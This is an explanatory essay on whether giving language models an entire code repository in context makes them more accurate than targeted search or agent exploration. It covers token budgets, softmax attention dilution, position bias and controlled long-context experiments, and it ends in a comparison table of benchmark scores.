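# Whether reading a whole codebase makes language models more accurate

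## How code reaches a model, and what reading everything can mean

Large language models are programs that learn from a large body of text to predict what text comes next. Programmers use them to answer questions about software, review changes and fix bugs. The software usually sits in a repository, or codebase, which consists of the folders holding a project's source files, tests, settings and documentation. Many people who work with these models assume that a model is more accurate when it has read the whole repository than when it looks up only the parts it seems to need. This assumption affects how much code goes into each request. It also affects oversight, because a person supervising an AI system's work on code may want to require the system to read everything before changing anything.

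### Tokens, windows and the size of a repository

A model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. According to Google's *Understand and count tokens*, a token in its Gemini models is about four characters long, and 100 tokens make 60 to 80 English words. The context window is the most tokens a model can take in at once. Anthropic's developer page *Context windows* compares it to a "working memory" and says the model's own answer counts toward the limit.

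What a model writes about a program comes from its training or from its context, the text in the window at that moment. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* starts from this point to explain wrong answers. Training stores general knowledge of programming languages and popular libraries in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. It provides no knowledge of private code absent from the training text, or of a change a colleague made this morning. If the file that determines the answer is missing from the context, the model can still produce a fluent answer by guessing from what similar programs usually look like.

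How much code fits depends on how many tokens a line of code takes, and estimates vary. Kovrigin, Eliseeva and colleagues (2024), in *On The Importance of Reasoning for Context Retrieval in Repository-Level Code Editing*, measured a set of 119 code changes from 39 GitHub projects. The repositories averaged 1,055 files, 186,000 lines and 1.4 million tokens, or about 7.5 tokens a line. In an announcement quoted by Willison (2024), the startup Magic AI equated 100 million tokens with about 10 million lines, or about 10 tokens a line. The table applies both rates to three sizes of repository and compares the results with 922,000 tokens, the largest input that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra accepts.

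| Repository | Lines | Tokens at 7.5 a line | Tokens at 10 a line | Compared with a 922,000-token input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10,000 | 75,000 | 100,000 | 8 to 11% of it |
| Medium | 186,000 | 1.4 million | 1.9 million | 1.5 to 2 times as large |
| Very large | 10 million | 75 million | 100 million | 81 to 108 times as large |

Android Authority reported a more cautious rule of thumb from Google, that a million tokens hold 30,000 lines, or about 33 tokens a line. That looks high, since even an 80-character line is only 20 tokens by Google's own conversion. At any of the three rates, the small repository fits and the other two do not.

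The leading models of late 2026 have nearly the same limit. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, has a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which 922,000 can be input, according to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the same figures for the earlier model. Claude Fable 5.2, also from November, has a window of one million, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, and Google Cloud's *Long context* describes a million as standard for Gemini. A few smaller companies offer larger windows. SiliconANGLE's *Refiant goes where rivals only promised with a 10 million-token AI model* (2026) reports the startup's claim that its model can take in an entire enterprise codebase at once. At 10 tokens a line, ten million tokens are a million lines, which would cover many companies' code but only a tenth of the very large repository. Mirendil (2026) also offers a ten-million-token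 model, Fern, but advertises the window as room for days of an agent's work.

The advertised maximum is often larger than the window people use. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, defaults to a shorter one. *Codex 中 GPT-5.6 Sol 百万上下文放开* (杨, 2026) reports that when OpenAI let ChatGPT subscribers raise it to about 1.05 million tokens for the model GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI engineer described the default as a compromise between performance and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million input tokens, but the rate doubles for the whole request above 272,000 tokens, so a full input costs nearly $15. The companies also store processed text and charge less to reuse it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists $8 per million tokens for new input and $0.20 for stored input.

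### One bug report by three routes

Suppose a user of a company's billing software writes, "Invoices exported from the Auckland office carry yesterday's date." The export code in billing/export.py calls a function in core/clock.py that converts local time to Greenwich time before it takes the date. Auckland is about half a day ahead of Greenwich, so every morning invoice gets the wrong day. The fix belongs in core/clock.py, which the user has never heard of.

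A team could put the whole repository in one prompt. A script joins all the files, writes each file's path above its text and adds the bug report at the end. In this single-shot use, the model produces a patch, a list of lines to change, in one answer without tools or further steps. The faulty function is certainly in the context, without anyone having to guess that it mattered. The model still has to pick it out from everything else, including any similar date functions, and it cannot run the tests to check its repair. If the repository is as large as the average one that Kovrigin and colleagues measured, it does not fit in the prompt, and somebody must decide which files to leave out.

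In pre-selected retrieval, a separate search step makes that decision before the model starts. A common method, BM25, scores each file by the words it shares with the bug report and gives rare words more weight. Other systems compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a passage. In the example, BM25 would rank billing/export.py highly because the words "invoice" and "export" occur often in it. The file core/clock.py may contain neither word, so the search could miss it. A model that receives only the export code can hide the symptom, perhaps by adding a day for Auckland, but it cannot repair a function it has not received. Such misses are common when the search method is crude and only a small amount of text is kept. Kovrigin and colleagues ran one BM25 search for each of 300 real bug reports, kept about 500 tokens of results, and retrieved the file that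 needed changing about 30% of the time.

A coding agent, which is a language model that works in steps with tools, chooses what to read as it goes. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* calls this approach "just in time". The agent keeps file paths and loads the contents only when it needs them. Here it might search the repository for "invoice", open billing/export.py, notice the call into core/clock.py, open that file, correct the conversion, add a test with an Auckland time and run the test suite. Each result helps it choose the next step, as do folder names and file sizes. Anthropic acknowledges that exploring this way is slower than fetching material prepared in advance, and that an agent without good guidance can waste time on dead ends or miss key information. Its own agent, Claude Code, combines the two methods by loading a project's instruction files at the start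 and searching for the rest.

On long jobs an agent's context fills up, and many systems then use compaction, in which the model summarises the work so far and the summary replaces the original text. Claude Code continues with the summary and the five files it accessed most recently. An agent may therefore have opened core/clock.py an hour ago and no longer have any of its text in context when it writes the edit. A log of the files an agent opened is not proof that the model had their text when it needed it.

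### Three demands in one phrase

A supervisor who tells an AI system to "read everything" could want it to load all the code into one context, read each file in full before editing it, or look at every file at some point. These instructions would give the model very different amounts of text.

Having all the code in one context means that every line of the repository is in the context window while the model writes its answer. For the medium repository, that is at least 1.4 million tokens.

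Reading each touched file in full before an edit takes far fewer tokens than reading the whole repository, and it stops an agent from changing a function after seeing only the twenty lines around a search result. In the repositories that Kovrigin and colleagues measured, the average file is about 1,300 tokens and the average change touched 4.3 files. If those files were of average length, they would total fewer than 6,000 tokens, about 0.4% of the repository. Files that people change are probably longer than average, but even ten times that amount would fit easily in any current context window.

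In partitioned reading, a model examines every file over many separate passes, each with a small fresh context. At 100,000 tokens a pass, the medium repository takes 14 passes. A lead agent can assign these passes to subagents with clean context windows, each of which returns a summary, often of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens by Anthropic's account. At that length, the lead agent holds at most 28,000 tokens of summaries. The very large repository, at 10 tokens a line, would need about a thousand passes. Anthropic has found that Claude Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand subagents, so this is feasible, but their summaries would total one or two million tokens and could overflow the lead agent's own window. A person or model would then have to summarise the summaries. A fault in how two files read in different passes interact will be found only if the summaries preserve the relevant details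 of both.

Evidence for or against one of these demands does not automatically apply to the others. If accuracy falls as a prompt grows from ten thousand tokens to a million, that is evidence against loading the whole repository, but very weak evidence about whether an agent should read a 1,300-token file before changing it. Similarly, an experiment in which full-file reading prevented careless edits would not show that the remaining thousand files belong in the prompt. Partitioned reading avoids very long contexts but loses whatever each summary leaves out.

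### The case for reading everything, and the case against

A function's behaviour may depend on distant parts of the codebase, such as a default in a settings file, a class that overrides it in another folder, or a name that the program assembles only when it runs. A text search for the function's name will find the override but will usually miss the settings default and the assembled name. A model with all the code in its context has a chance to connect all three to the function.

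A model that searches a codebase also lacks information about what it has missed. Kovrigin and colleagues tested this in 2024 with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early and now very weak model, by varying how agents decided to stop searching. Some stopped at a fixed amount of text, some when the model made no further search request, and some only after the model had answered a separate question about whether it had enough. More elaborate reasoning made the collected code more relevant, but the share of the needed code that the agents found correlated much more strongly with the amount they collected (about 0.5) than with the level of reasoning (about 0.1). The model was better at assessing the code it had collected than at detecting what was missing. Current models are far stronger, so the size of that gap may have changed, but any reader who has seen only part of a codebase faces the same logical difficulty.

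Claims that something does not exist depend most on covering the whole repository. A single unread file can make "nothing else calls this function" or "every page checks the user's permission" false. Finding a bug only requires reading the right place, but truthfully reporting that there are none of a certain kind requires someone or something to check every place where one could be.

Advocates of long windows add that small ones also lose information when an agent has to compress its history. Zhang calculates that a 128,000-token window forces an agent to do this every half hour, and that each round may discard a detail it needs later. His example is MiMo-V2.5-Pro, a model with a million-token window, which wrote a complete compiler in 4.3 hours and 672 tool calls and passed all 233 hidden tests. This is good evidence that long windows suit long jobs, but the agent used the space to keep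 more of its own history, which is different from loading a repository at the start.

The opposing view is that surplus code does harm. Anthropic warns that more context "isn't automatically better", because accuracy and recall decline as tokens accumulate, and its engineers advise developers to find the smallest set of useful tokens for the job. One proposed mechanism is attention dilution, in which a model gives relevant tokens less weight as others join them. Most of a repository is surplus for most tasks. The average change that Kovrigin and colleagues studied altered about 207 lines out of 186,000, roughly one in 900, and although a programmer must understand more code than she alters, she rarely needs all of it. Sometimes an ordinary text search can cover the repository in the model's place. It checks every file for a given name, however large the repository, and returns a short list.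 It misses names that the program assembles at run time, but for many questions about whether something is absent, it is complete and takes little compute.

As a partial answer, Google Cloud reports "near-perfect retrieval (>99%)" for Gemini's long window. But finding a stated fact in a long text is easier than following a value through five files and noticing where it goes wrong. The companies also have commercial interests, since Refiant and Google sell long windows, and Anthropic sells both long windows and an agent that searches. Both sides agree that missing code and surplus code can each cause mistakes, but they disagree about which causes more. The answer may well differ between a small repair and a security review.

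### Resolve rate, faithfulness and what each kind of evidence can show

Many of the bug-fixing experiments use SWE-bench, a collection of 2,294 real problem reports from 12 GitHub repositories, or SWE-bench Lite, a selection of 300 of those reports. The usual measure is the resolve rate, the share of reported bugs for which the model's patch passes the project's tests. For answers and reviews, where there may be no test to run, researchers often measure faithfulness, which is whether the code the model was given supports what it says about that code. A faithful answer can still be wrong. If a model receives only billing/export.py and reports that this file does no time conversion of its own, the statement is faithful even though the invoices still carry the wrong date.

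Controlled tests with long inputs can isolate the effect of length because they keep the question fixed and vary only the surrounding text, but their tasks are often simpler than real programming. Bug-fixing experiments show whether more code leads to more working patches, but they cannot detect damage that the project's tests do not cover, and they seldom include claims that something is missing from the code. Benchmarks that track which files an agent opened can separate a failure to find code from a failure to use it, provided that experts marked all the necessary code. Faithfulness studies catch invented statements about code but miss errors that occur because the model never received the relevant files. Records of agents at work show what happens on real projects over weeks or months. However, the agents that read more may also have had harder tasks, a newer model or a more careful user,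 and separating these causes requires an experiment.

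## Why longer input can weaken attention

The argument that surplus code does harm rests partly on how language models combine information. Nearly all of them are transformers, which use a step called attention to set how much each token contributes to the output. In standard attention, these contributions are shares of a fixed total, so each added token reduces the share left for the others.

### From scores to weights

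Suppose a model has the whole billing repository in its context and is about to write the corrected line for core/clock.py. It represents each token as a long list of numbers. It computes a query from the list at its current position, representing the kind of information that would help there. It also computes a key and a value from every token's list. The key represents what the token offers, and the value is the content the token can pass on. The model multiplies the query and a key number by number and adds the products to get a score, which is high when the query and key match.

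A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights. If the scores are s₁ to sₙ, the weight of token i is

e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(sₙ))

where e is about 2.718. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights always add up to one and none is ever exactly zero. Finally, the model multiplies each value by its weight and adds the results, so a token with a weight of 0.02 supplies only a fiftieth of the mixture.

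One such calculation is called a head. Models run many heads side by side and stack many layers, each working on the output of the layer below. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the description of a large Chinese model released in July 2026, lists 96 attention heads and 93 layers.

### How the weight thins out

Take one relevant token whose score is g points above the scores of n other tokens, which are all equal. Dividing the softmax formula through by the others' common term leaves

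weight = e^g / (e^g + n)

With a lead of g = 10, e^g is about 22,000. The relevant token dominates a thousand others and almost vanishes among a million.

| Other tokens (n) | Weight at a lead of 10 | Lead needed for a weight of 0.96 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 10.0 |
| 100,000 | 0.18 | 14.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 16.9 |

The weight stays constant only if e^g grows in proportion to n, so the lead g must grow with ln n, the natural logarithm of n. For each tenfold increase in length, g must increase by 2.3 points.

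Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that an ordinary transformer cannot keep its attention focused on a few tokens as the input grows indefinitely. Because the vocabulary of tokens is finite, attention scores stay between fixed limits however long the input is. If the highest and lowest scores differ by at most δ, no token's weight in an input of n tokens can exceed e^δ / n. To illustrate this, they trained a tiny one-head network to pick the largest item from sets of up to 16. It was right 98.6% of the time with 16 items and 12.4% of the time with 16,384. The proof covers every head that reads the whole input, but the length at which attention loses focus depends on δ.

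By the same arithmetic, the effect of "reading everything" depends heavily on how much text that means. At a lead of 10, adding a 1,300-token file to a context of 20,000 tokens lowers the relevant token's weight from 0.52 to 0.51. Loading a repository of 1.4 million tokens lowers it to less than 0.02. Similar-looking code lowers the weight far more per token than unrelated code does. A token in the wrong date function that scored as high as the relevant token would take as much weight as 22,000 ordinary tokens.

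### Dilution inside trained models

Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, tested for this effect in a small model trained to identify which document in its context answers a question. They trained it with 256 documents at a time and tested it with 500 to 10,000, where 10,000 documents came to about a million tokens. With more documents, the relevant document's share of the attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01 in the layer where the model begins to select its answer. The total output shrank by only about a third, because content from irrelevant documents replaced much of what was lost. Accuracy on a set of web search questions fell from 95.8% to 0.2%.

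Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which had no special training for the task, fell from 95.0% to 16.2% on the same test. An ordinary search tool fell almost as far, from 95.5% to 20.2%. The tool compares the question with one document at a time, so its documents do not share a fixed total of attention weight, and dilution cannot explain its drop. The larger collections held many more near-matches for each question, which made the right document harder to pick out. Most of Gemini's drop may therefore come from this added difficulty, and only a little from dilution.

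*LongGuard* (2026), a study of models that flag unsafe text, separates the effect of length from the effect of dilution more cleanly. In the six models whose internals the researchers examined, the attention weight on an unsafe passage shrank as harmless text was added around it. When the researchers repeated the passage within the long input, its total weight was higher at 32,000 tokens than it had been at about 250. The weight shrank because the proportion of relevant text fell, not because of length alone.

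Defenders of long inputs can reasonably reply that a faulty function is seldom a single token. If 100 of its tokens each have an attention score 10 higher than those of a million other tokens, together they receive 0.69 of the attention weight. Having many attention heads also helps. With 5,000 documents, Gollapudi and colleagues found that at least one head in the layer they examined ranked the right document first for 33% of questions, but the model answered only 19% correctly, so later steps failed to use some of the available information. With 10,000 documents, even the best layer had such a head for only 14% of questions.

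### Why the start and the end can count for more

The dilution formula doesn't account for a token's position. Language models use causal masking, so each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it, and this gives early tokens more routes to the output. If three tokens are weighted equally, the third is an even mixture of all three after one layer. The second layer averages the first-layer results for all three positions, each of which includes the first token. The first token's share therefore rises to 11/18, compared with 5/18 for the second and 2/18 for the third. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a network made only of attention layers, the first token's share keeps growing with depth until it has all the influence.

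Real models do not collapse in this way, because other parts of their design give more influence to tokens near the end of the input. Many position encodings, which represent the distance between tokens, favour recent tokens. Residual connections add each layer's result to a token's existing representation instead of replacing it, so the last token keeps much of its own content. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, added residual connections to the theory and compared its predictions with the measured influence of each position in ten trained models. The average mismatch, on a scale from zero to one, fell from 0.62 under Wu and colleagues' version to 0.09. Influence was often higher at both ends of the input than in the middle.

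The weak middle may exist even before training. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, found it in networks with random weights, with and without a common position encoding. Standard training did not remove it, though he does not regard it as insurmountable. Huan and Yuan (2026), in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, are more cautious. Their analysis does not establish that causal masking and residual connections always produce a weak middle. A preference for the end also depends on the task and on how the model forms its output.

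All of this research concerns influence, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave open how influence relates to wrong answers. Their main comparison used inputs of only 256 tokens, and Chowdhury's used 2,048, so neither can show how well a model would use a fact halfway through a million tokens of code. Testing that requires experiments that move the fact to different positions in the input and score the model's answers.

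Another reason models give heavy weight to the start of the input is the attention sink. A head's attention weights must total one even when nothing in the input is relevant to it, and trained models usually put the surplus on the first token. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin, 2026) cites a measurement by Qiu and colleagues in which the first token received 46.7% of all attention in a model with 15 billion parameters. Adding a gate that lets a head reduce its own output cut that share to 4.8%. But in the very small models that Rizwan and colleagues trained, the sink and the preference for certain positions changed independently, so removing one may not remove the other.

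### Remedies, and the models that use them

Since the lead has to grow with ln n, engineers can multiply every score by a factor that rises with ln n. In *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) proved for a simplified model that this is the right rate. If the factor is too small, attention spreads out evenly, and if it is too large, each token draws only on itself. They list Alibaba's 2023 Qwen models among those that scale scores this way. The exact rate depends on the assumptions, and a rival analysis with random scores arrives at the square root of ln n. *AdaRoPE* (2026) argues that heads differ too much for one factor to suit them all.

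Scaling helps a model find a single fact far more than it helps the model follow a variable through a series of assignments, which is closer to debugging. *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026) reports that, for an experimental model tested on 64,000 tokens, scaling raised accuracy from 1% to 100% at retrieving a planted fact, but only from 0% to 21% at following a variable. Even at 16,000 tokens, the model followed the variable correctly only 19% of the time with scaling and 17% without, so dilution cannot have been its main difficulty with that task.

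Sparse attention removes most tokens before the softmax step. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese model family with a million-token window, describes layers that compress neighbouring tokens into single entries, score the entries with a small indexer and pass only the highest-scoring ones to attention. Other layers compress the text much more heavily and keep every entry. In the smaller version, V4-Flash, 21 layers select 512 entries each and 20 read the input compressed 128 to 1, according to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026). *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes V4-Flash's successor, which uses a newer form of compressed sparse attention in 38 of its 40 layers. The other two read only nearby text.

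With 511 competitors and a lead of 10, the relevant entry would have a weight of 0.98 however long the input was. But the indexer can leave out that entry, much as a text search can miss core/clock.py. In the heavily compressed layers, each entry blends 128 tokens, or roughly 13 to 17 lines of code. Loading the whole repository into such a model moves the search inside the model, where a supervisor has no log of opened files to check for what was missed.

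Hybrid models replace most attention layers with linear ones, which carry a running summary of fixed size from token to token. *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026) shows that the fixed size limits recall unless the model keeps some layers that can reach the whole input. Kimi K3 has 69 linear layers and 24 gated full-attention layers. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes another million-token hybrid and names Qwen3.5 and Nemotron 3 as earlier examples. Dilution can still occur in the full-attention layers that remain. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot released in November 2026, uses DeepSeek's sparse attention instead of full attention in all 24 of those layers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish much less about their leading closed models, so outsiders cannot tell which remedies GPT-6.2 Astra or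 Claude Fable 5.2 uses.

Training on long inputs can also increase the leads that heads produce. In the million-token test by Gollapudi and colleagues, MSA-4B, which was trained on much longer inputs, answered 16% of questions, compared with 0.2% for their model. MSA-4B was also about seven times larger, so training length may not explain the whole difference. Adding scaling and a sparse selection step to the smaller model raised its score to about 20%, level with the search tool. *FocuSFT* (2026) changed the training method instead and raised the share of attention on the content of a 4,096-token agent session from 13.5% to 41.4%.

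### How large a lead real code produces

Theory can establish that ordinary softmax attention becomes harder to focus as the input grows, but the size of the loss depends on how far trained heads score the relevant tokens above the rest. Veličković and colleagues gave a Python file of about 4,000 tokens to two small Google models, Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B, and recorded the gap between the highest and lowest score in each head. That gap is an upper limit on how far any token's score can exceed another's.

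The average gap was about 5.7 in the smaller model and 5.8 in the larger. If every other token had the lowest score, a lead of 5.7 would give one token about 7% of the weight in that file and 0.03% among a million tokens. But the widest gap in the smaller model was 14.8, which would give the token 72% of the weight among a million, and the widest in the larger was 32.7, which would give it nearly all. The loss could therefore be severe or almost nonexistent, depending on which heads a task relies on. Both models also date from 2024 and use ordinary attention. The formula cannot predict how many more bugs a 2026 model with sparse or hybrid layers and long training inputs would miss with 1.4 million tokens of code in its context than with 20,000.

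## Controlled tests of length, position and distracting text

A model with the whole billing repository in its context might still propose a patch for the Auckland invoices that fixes nothing. It may have failed to find the conversion function in core/clock.py because the complaint and the code share no words. It may have used the function poorly because of where the file appeared in the prompt (a position effect). A similar date function elsewhere (a distractor) may have misled it. Or it may have found the right function but reasoned badly about it simply because the input was long.

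These causes need different remedies. A better search helps a model that cannot find the function, reordering the files helps with a position effect, and removing near-duplicates reduces distraction. If length itself lowers accuracy, only a shorter input will help. Controlled tests try to tell the causes apart by changing one thing at a time.

### Where the answer stands

The best-known test of position, *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), is now mostly of historical interest. It used 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google and that a Wikipedia paragraph could answer. The researchers gave each model a question with 10, 20 or 30 passages of up to 100 tokens each. One passage contained the answer, and the others were the closest matches a search tool found that did not. The researchers varied where the answer passage appeared in the list.

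Accuracy was usually highest when the passage containing the answer came first or last, and lowest when it was in the middle. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 56.1% of the questions correctly from memory, with no passages, and 88.3% when it received only the passage containing the answer. When it received 20 or 30 passages with that one in the worst position, it scored lower than it had from memory, even though the passages totaled at most 3,000 tokens.

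A longer context window did not help GPT-3.5 Turbo on inputs that also fitted the shorter one. The accuracy curves for its 4,000-token and 16,000-token versions were almost identical on those inputs.

Liu and colleagues also tested a much simpler task, in which the model had to find a random key in a list of up to 300 key-value pairs and return its value. Claude 1.3 was nearly perfect. The 16,000-token GPT-3.5 Turbo fell to 45.6% at its worst, but it scored 100% when the key came before the list as well as after it. When the key comes only at the end, a model that reads from start to end has to process every entry without any information about which one matters. The same change made little difference with the Wikipedia passages, where the model had to choose among near-matches. Still, it is easy to put a bug report both before and after the code.

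Position affected accuracy differently in later models. *HELMET* (2024) extended the test to 128,000 tokens and placed the answer at six depths. Most models did best when the answer was near the end, and in long inputs they often did better when it was in the middle than at the start. Putting the most important files first because of the 2023 result would therefore have been a poor choice for many 2024 models.

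Training can also reduce the effect of position. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) describes a model trained on questions whose answers could lie in any short stretch of a text of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. After this training, the model lost much less accuracy when the relevant information was in the middle of the text.

In *Context Rot* (July 2025), Hong, Troynikov and Huber placed a fact at 11 positions in long texts and found no notable effect of position in the 18 models they tested. But looking up one planted fact is easy, and position did affect performance on a copying task in the same study. Only a test on real code can show whether the position of a target file in a repository prompt matters.

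### Length without distraction

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to remove every cause except length. Their prompts put the evidence first, then filler, then the question. They used four tasks:

- adding up three of 50 listed variables
- GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with worked steps included in the evidence
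- MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions
- HumanEval, which asks for a short Python function that fits a description

The main tests used two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, with essays by the investor Paul Graham as filler.

To check that a model could still find the evidence, the researchers asked it in a separate run to recite the evidence and the question word for word, and counted any difference as a failure. With 30,000 tokens of filler, equivalent to 3,000 to 4,000 lines of code, Llama recited the text correctly for 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems, the same share as without filler. Yet its accuracy on MMLU fell from 63.2% to 39.0%, where guessing among the four options would give 25%. Mistral's score on HumanEval fell from 34.8% to zero, although it recited those problems more reliably with the filler than without. Much of the decline appeared with less filler; at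 7,500 tokens, Llama's score at adding variables had already dropped from 96% to 37%.

A model that can recite a text on request may still fail to use it when answering a question. The MMLU prompt also required the model to give the number of the correct option immediately, without working through the problem first. Failure to find the evidence could therefore still explain some of the drop in accuracy.

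Du and colleagues ran three more versions of the test that address much of this objection. In the first, they replaced the essays with whitespace. In the second, they put the whitespace before the evidence, so that the evidence and the question were adjacent. In the third, they masked the filler, so the model's attention skipped it entirely. The table shows how many percentage points Llama lost at 30,000 tokens.

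| Task | Score without filler | Essays between | Whitespace between | Whitespace first | Masked filler between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding variables | 96 to 97% | 85.0 | 48.0 | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| GSM8K | 86 to 88% | 12.3 | 7.0 | 7.1 | 19.6 |
| MMLU | 63% | 24.2 | 20.2 | 19.4 | 21.1 |
| HumanEval | 57% | 47.6 | 31.7 | 18.3 | 50.0 |

Essays lowered scores more than whitespace did on every task, so distraction accounts for part of the original loss. On MMLU that part was small, since whitespace alone lowered the score by 20 points.

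The masked version rules out both distraction and attention dilution, because masked tokens take no share of the softmax weight. But the evidence was still 30,000 positions from the question, and Du and colleagues link the loss to a bias towards positions seen in training. When the whitespace came first, the evidence was close to the question, but the whitespace could still draw attention away from it. No version removed both the distance and the extra tokens, so "length itself" may be two separate effects. Masking also creates an input unlike anything in ordinary training, which may be why Llama scored only 7.3% on HumanEval with masked filler, against 25.6% with whitespace in the same place.

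Larger models lost much less. Du and colleagues tested three larger, closed models. They added only whitespace and did not measure recitation. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 added the variables perfectly at every length. At 30,000 tokens, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on GSM8K, 3.1 on HumanEval and 1.0 on MMLU. Gemini lost 3.9 points on MMLU, but its GSM8K score was 8.6 points higher with whitespace at 15,000 tokens and 6.2 points higher at 30,000. On HumanEval, it lost 11.0 points at 7,500 tokens but only 1.8 at 30,000.

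Such irregular changes are hard to attribute to length. The researchers ran every experiment once, and a 3.1-point change on HumanEval is only five of its 164 problems. Claude Sonnet lost 6.0 points on GSM8K and 67.6 on MMLU. Its MMLU score fell to 14.6%, well below guessing, so the model may have been refusing or answering in a form that the scoring missed. Claude Sonnet's published results for adding variables and for HumanEval are identical at every length, which looks like a copying mistake, so they support no conclusion. The paper presents strong evidence that length alone harmed two small models, but only weak evidence that it harmed the large models of the time.

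The researchers' remedy is to have the model copy out the relevant evidence, then answer from a new prompt containing only that evidence and the question. With 26,250 tokens of essay filler, this raised Mistral's score on GSM8K from 35.5% to 66.7%. The method also added 5.6 points when there was no filler, so a little of the gain came from something other than a shorter input. With GPT-4o on two sets of questions from RULER, an established test of long inputs, the largest gain was 4.0 points, at 32,000 tokens on the harder set. There was no gain on the easier set at 128,000 tokens.

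A coding agent does something similar when it sends a subagent to read a large folder and report back. Both methods lose whatever the first step leaves out.

### Wording, near-matches and the surrounding text

*Context Rot* tested models including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3, which are larger than those in Du and colleagues' main tests. Its publisher, Chroma, sells retrieval software and so benefits if customers distrust long inputs. Chroma released the code needed to repeat the tests.

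Most such tests plant a fact, or "needle", in a long text and then ask about it in nearly the same words. Hong and colleagues varied the wording by writing eight needles for each of two questions, some close to the question in meaning and some only loosely related, as measured with embeddings. In short inputs, the better models found even the loosely related needles. As the input grew, accuracy fell faster for those than for the close matches. The needle and the question had not changed, so the extra text must have caused the fall.

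Bug reports are often loosely worded in this sense. A model needs outside knowledge of time zones to connect the Auckland complaint with the faulty code. Hong and colleagues describe an earlier test, NoLiMa, that also requires outside knowledge. For example, the model must say who has been to Helsinki when the text mentions only that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. Models did much worse on NoLiMa than on tests whose needles repeat the words of the question.

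The researchers then added distractors. The question asked for the best writing advice from a college classmate, and the correct answer was to write every week. One distractor attributed different advice to a college professor, and another gave the classmate's worst advice. A single distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the drop grew as the input got longer. Some distractors caused wrong answers much more often than others.

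When they failed, Claude models tended to report that they could find no answer, while GPT models most often gave a confident wrong one. A supervisor can handle the first kind of failure much more easily, because it prompts another look. Repositories contain many natural distractors, such as old versions of a function, imitation versions written for tests, and helpers with nearly the same name.

All 18 models also did better when Hong and colleagues shuffled the sentences of the filler text than when they left its argument intact. The researchers had not expected this and offer no firm explanation. Code is at least as tightly organised as an essay, so a repository might be a difficult background in the same way, but shuffling its lines would break the program.

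Another experiment more closely resembles the choice between reading everything and searching. It tested models on 306 questions about a user's past conversations with an assistant, giving them either a full history of about 113,000 tokens or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did better with only the relevant parts. Letting models reason before they answered improved both scores but did not close the gap. The Claude models had the largest gaps, mostly because they declined to answer. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4's answer stated that the history did not give two dates that were in it.

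The 300 tokens in the focused version came from human labels of what each question needed, so its results show the most that a search could achieve. A real search would miss some of the needed text and return some irrelevant text. The experiment therefore shows that surplus text reduces accuracy, but it cannot show that a model that searches would beat one that reads everything.

The last task, which needed no understanding, was to copy a sequence of 25 to 10,000 words made up of one word repeated, with a single different word somewhere in it. All the models did worse as the sequence grew. They were most likely to put the different word in the right place when it came near the start, and several produced words that were not in the input. Because the output grew with the input, the test measured long writing as well as long reading. This result is a reason to have an agent change only the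 necessary lines after reading a file, instead of retyping the whole file.

### How much of the loss remains in 2026

The models in these experiments are now old, and newer models score much higher. One test used on the newer models is GraphWalks, an OpenAI dataset that fills the prompt with a network of links between random codes. In the harder version, breadth-first search, the model starts from one code and follows links outward step by step. In the easier version, "Parents", it lists the codes that link directly to a given code. The score, F1, combines the share of the model's answers that are correct with the share of all the correct answers that it found.

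Agentpedia, a website about coding agents, quotes GraphWalks results from Anthropic's June 2026 system card. The results cover Claude Mythos 5, the restricted-access counterpart of Claude Fable 5, and the older Claude Opus 4.8. The table lists them with the earlier results, but because the tests differ, only the two scores within a row are comparable.

| Model | Test | Score on the shorter input | Score on the longer input |
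|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU with essay filler | 63.2% without filler | 39.0% at 30,000 tokens |
| GPT-4o | MMLU with whitespace | 82.4% without filler | 81.4% at 30,000 tokens |
| GPT-4o | RULER, harder questions | 71.2% at 4,000 tokens | 63.2% at 128,000 tokens |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | GraphWalks, breadth-first | 85.9 at 256,000 tokens | 68.1 at 1 million tokens |
| Claude Mythos 5 | GraphWalks, breadth-first | 91.1 at 256,000 tokens | 79.4 at 1 million tokens |

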